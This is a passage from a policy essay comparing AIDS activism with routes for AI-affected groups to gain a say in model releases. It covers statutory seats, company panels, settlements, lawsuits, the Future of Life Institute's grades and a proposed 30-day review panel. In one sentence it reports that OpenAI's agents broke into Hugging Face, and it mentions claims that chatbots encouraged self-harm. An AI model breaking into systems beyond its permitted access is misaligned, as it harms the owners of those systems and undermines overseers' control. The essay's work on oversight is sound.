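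Gay men with AIDS could also find one another through existing organisations. Epstein contrasts them with people with haemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from blood products. Haemophilia affects about one person in ten thousand, and those who had it lived far apart and organised late. Jonathan Wadleigh, who founded the main haemophilia activist group, began by attending ACT UP meetings in Boston, where he was often the only straight person. People harmed by AI are likely to be scattered too, and may need to start organising inside existing consumer, disability or digital rights groups.

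Companies and officials can fairly object that nobody elected these groups. Nobody elected the AIDS activists either, and they were not typical of people with AIDS. In a survey of 413 members of ACT UP's New York chapter, 80 percent were men, 78 percent were white, and most did not have HIV. Michelle Roland, a prominent activist in San Francisco, later said that she "never represented 'people with AIDS'" and that she represented only activists.

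A convener could choose representatives by a method that outsiders can check. Saying that nobody elected the AI companies' executives is true, but it isn't a good answer to doubts about the representatives' own standing. Some affected groups have members who could vote, such as voice actors, whose association signed the September letter to Trump. For more scattered groups, a convener could advertise, publish its criteria and draw names at random from those who qualify. It should also define each seat narrowly, because nobody can speak for everyone whom AI affects. A bereaved parent, for example, can speak credibly about chatbots and children.

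### Five routes to standing

An accountability group could seek a seat created by law, a place on a company's panel or a negotiated agreement. It could also go to court or grade companies from outside. The table compares what each route could give the group.

| Route | Seat | Vote | Sight of the evidence | Freedom to publish | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat by law | Yes | If the law provides one | Yes, under secrecy rules | Conclusions, but not secrets | A court might enforce the seat, but not the advice |
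| Company panel | As long as the company wishes | Advisory at most | What the company shares | What the contract allows | Resignation, unless the contract offers more |
| Negotiated agreement | If the parties agree one | Unlikely | For the length of the agreement | Often limited | A court can enforce a binding agreement |
| Lawsuit | No | No | Internal documents, usually after the harm | Court orders may restrict it | Damages or a court order |
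| Outside scoring | No | Only on the group's own grades | Public material and what companies volunteer | Complete | Publicity |

#### A seat by law

Congress has reserved seats for consumers on the FDA's device panels, and it could do the same for AI panels. Activists can influence such laws if they do detailed work in advance. In 1992 Harrington and Gonsalves read every AIDS research grant from the National Institutes of Health and proposed a better way to organise the research. Their report called for a stronger Office of AIDS Research, and Senator Ted Kennedy based an amendment on it.

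A reserved seat is useless if it stays empty, as many consumer seats at the FDA have. Congress could bar an AI panel from voting unless at least one consumer member and one affected member were present. It would also need to provide substitutes, or an official could block the panel's votes by leaving those seats vacant.

#### A place on a company's panel

Drug companies set up their own panels of AIDS activists, with mixed results. Hoffmann-La Roche had a Community Advisory Board while it was developing a new type of HIV drug that many scientists thought was promising. The company postponed a trial in 1991, offered to sell the drug, changed its mind and then made little progress. All the board's members resigned in early 1993, and activists threatened a boycott. Serving on the board had evidently given the members no other way to make the company act.

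A panel shared by several AI companies might be harder for any one of them to ignore. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a joint standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), in late 2026 or early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. A Chinese news report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), said SAFA would set rules for reporting incidents, support outside testing before release and accredit auditors. The people reportedly under consideration for its leadership included former officials, an investor and technical experts. None was being considered as a representative of consumers or people harmed by AI, but the list was not final and the companies had not yet approached everyone on it.

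The companies say they modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Austin objects that FINRA works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. The companies could at least copy FINRA's requirement that its board have more public members than industry members. FINRA counts anyone without significant ties to the industry as a public member, so accountability groups would still need to negotiate seats of their own. They have a better chance of getting them before SAFA opens than after it has settled its membership.

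Accountability groups should be careful about accepting money along with a panel seat. In 1992 Delaney's organisation took $150,000 from Burroughs Wellcome, which made the leading AIDS drug, to upgrade its computers. Opponents of the drug called this a "blood payment". Even a gift without conditions gives critics a reason to distrust a group's advice, as patient charities have found. An accountability group on an AI panel should refuse money from AI developers and name its main donors.

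#### A negotiated agreement

The activists negotiated an informal deal with Fauci. They got committee seats, and he wanted them to tone down their rhetoric. AI companies might want something similar from their critics. A group could reasonably promise not to reveal secrets, but promising to avoid public criticism would defeat the purpose of having a seat.

A court settlement would be easier to enforce. In 2019 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups settled lawsuits accusing Facebook of letting advertisers discriminate. Facebook agreed to let them test its advertising system and to meet them regularly for three years. The settlement gave the alliance limited access and a way to complain if Facebook broke its promises.

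An AI company might accept similar terms to settle an expensive lawsuit. But individual plaintiffs usually need compensation more than they need a monitoring role for an advocacy group, and a company may offer more money in return for silence. An organisation that brings its own claim is therefore better placed to insist on access.

#### Litigation

Courts can force a company to hand over internal documents, which neither a protest nor a letter to the Senate can do. According to the Future of Life Institute, families have filed a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm before a suicide. If a case goes to trial, the public may learn how the company tested its chatbot and what its staff knew.

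A lawsuit is a poor substitute for reviewing a model before release, because it usually begins after somebody has been harmed. The family of someone who died can show a court a direct injury, but an organisation worried about a future model usually can't. The threat of damages may still make companies more willing to consult affected people before release, even if their only reason is to have evidence of the consultation to show a jury.

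#### Grading companies from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, can assess a company without its permission. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine AI companies from public documents and a survey, up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

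| Company | Grade | Score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, or their answers may have given the graders more to credit. Either way, answering is itself one of the 37 indicators, so a company that cares about its grade has some reason to disclose more. This partly makes up for the fact that the institute has no right to the evidence.

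The institute also chooses what to ask. In this edition it added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents, two subjects that an official panel might have avoided.

The index's weakness is that graders can't see inside the companies. They gave OpenAI the highest mark for risk assessment, though only a C+, partly because it worked with a range of outside testers. The next month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Good testing doesn't prevent every accident, but graders with access to OpenAI's internal systems might have been more cautious.

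Companies may also question the institute's neutrality because it signed the September letter calling for binding standards. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group whose founder was one of the seven graders, signed it too. A campaigner can reasonably grade companies if readers know about the campaign, and the other graders included professors from several countries. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether campaigners graded more harshly than academics. FDA committee members have to state their votes aloud, and the graders could similarly publish their grades under their own names.

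Scoring companies is the easiest route to start with because a group can do it without anyone's consent. It can also help the group build the technical reputation that AIDS activists had before they got their seats. But a company that gets an F can still release its next model on schedule, so a group that only publishes grades has no part in the decision.

### Fitting a panel into 30 days

The US government's voluntary review allows up to 30 days with a model. A panel with public members could fit into that time if most of the preparation came first. Suppose it had 13 voting members:

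- Eight are technical experts, in fields such as model testing, computer security, statistics and mental health.
- Two are consumer representatives, whom consumer organisations elect for several years.
- Three come from affected communities, and the convener matches them to the model's likely risks. For a model with strong hacking skills, they might be a hospital's IT manager, a volunteer who maintains open-source software and a victim of online fraud.

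A majority is seven votes, so the five public members could not win alone but would need only two experts to agree with them. The panel could vote separately on whether the evidence is sound and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer hands over a nearly finished model. The convener announces the hearing and calls members from a pool it has already cleared. |
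| 1–2 | Members report any new ties, and staff confirm who can serve. |
| 1–14 | Independent assessors test the model and check the company's safety case. |
| 15 | Members receive the assessors' report, the safety case and a summary in plain English. |
| 20 | The public receives a version without dangerous details. |
| 23 | The panel questions the company and the assessors, hears from the public, and discusses secret material in a closed session. |
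| 24 | Members discuss the evidence, vote and explain their votes. |
| 27 | The panel publishes its reasons, including any dissent. |
| 30 | Whoever decides on the release replies in writing. |

Members would have eight days with the papers, compared with two or three weeks at the FDA. The assessors would have two weeks, which is less than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. Those 20 business days would take up 28 of the 30 calendar days and leave almost no time for a panel. Embedded assessors could ease the problem by starting during training and using the two weeks mainly to check the final version. If the company made major changes to the model halfway through, the convener would have to restart the review period.

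#### Why members need clearance beforehand

The FDA's procedure for electing a consumer representative takes about four months. If the convener began it on day 0, the review would end three months before anyone filled the seat. The FDA must also publish any conflict-of-interest waiver at least 15 days before a meeting. If the convener followed the same rule, staff would have to find a conflict, decide whether to excuse it and publish their reasons by day 8. Members who needed a security clearance to see classified test results could wait much longer.

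Checking members for conflicts of interest in advance is easier for AI than for drugs. The FDA deals with many companies and can't know which will matter to a future meeting. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, so members could declare their ties to all of them once a year, including discussions about jobs and the companies' donations to organisations the members help to run. On days 1 and 2, staff would only need to check for changes.

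The pool would have to be larger than the panel, because some people will be busy or have conflicts. Suppose each person in the pool has a 50 percent chance of being free and eligible, independently of the others. With six people in the pool for a particular kind of risk, the convener would have a 66 percent chance of filling all three affected-community seats; with ten, it would have a 95 percent chance. The convener should also pay members, or it will get mainly people whose employers let them take the time off.

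#### Delay and leaks

Delaying a useful product can do real harm, as AIDS activists knew well, and companies will raise this objection to a panel. A hospital, for example, might need a new model to find flaws in its own computers. But this panel would work within a period that the US review already allows, so it would add a delay only if the developer had planned to offer less time or if the panel found a problem worth fixing.

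Leaks are a more serious concern, because details of how a model helped to design a weapon could be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to attack their systems. They suggest letting only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Public members could work from that team's conclusions. They can judge whether a risk is acceptable without seeing instructions for a weapon, as long as they know how much the model would help an amateur make one.

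#### Who would reply on day 30

The last step in the timetable, the reply to the panel's advice, is the hardest to arrange in the United States, where no agency has to approve an AI model before it goes on sale. Until Congress requires such approval, the reply would have to come from the company, preferably from a board committee that can delay a release. The company could promise in a contract to publish its reply, with reasons, before releasing the model. It could still reject the panel's advice, as the FDA can.
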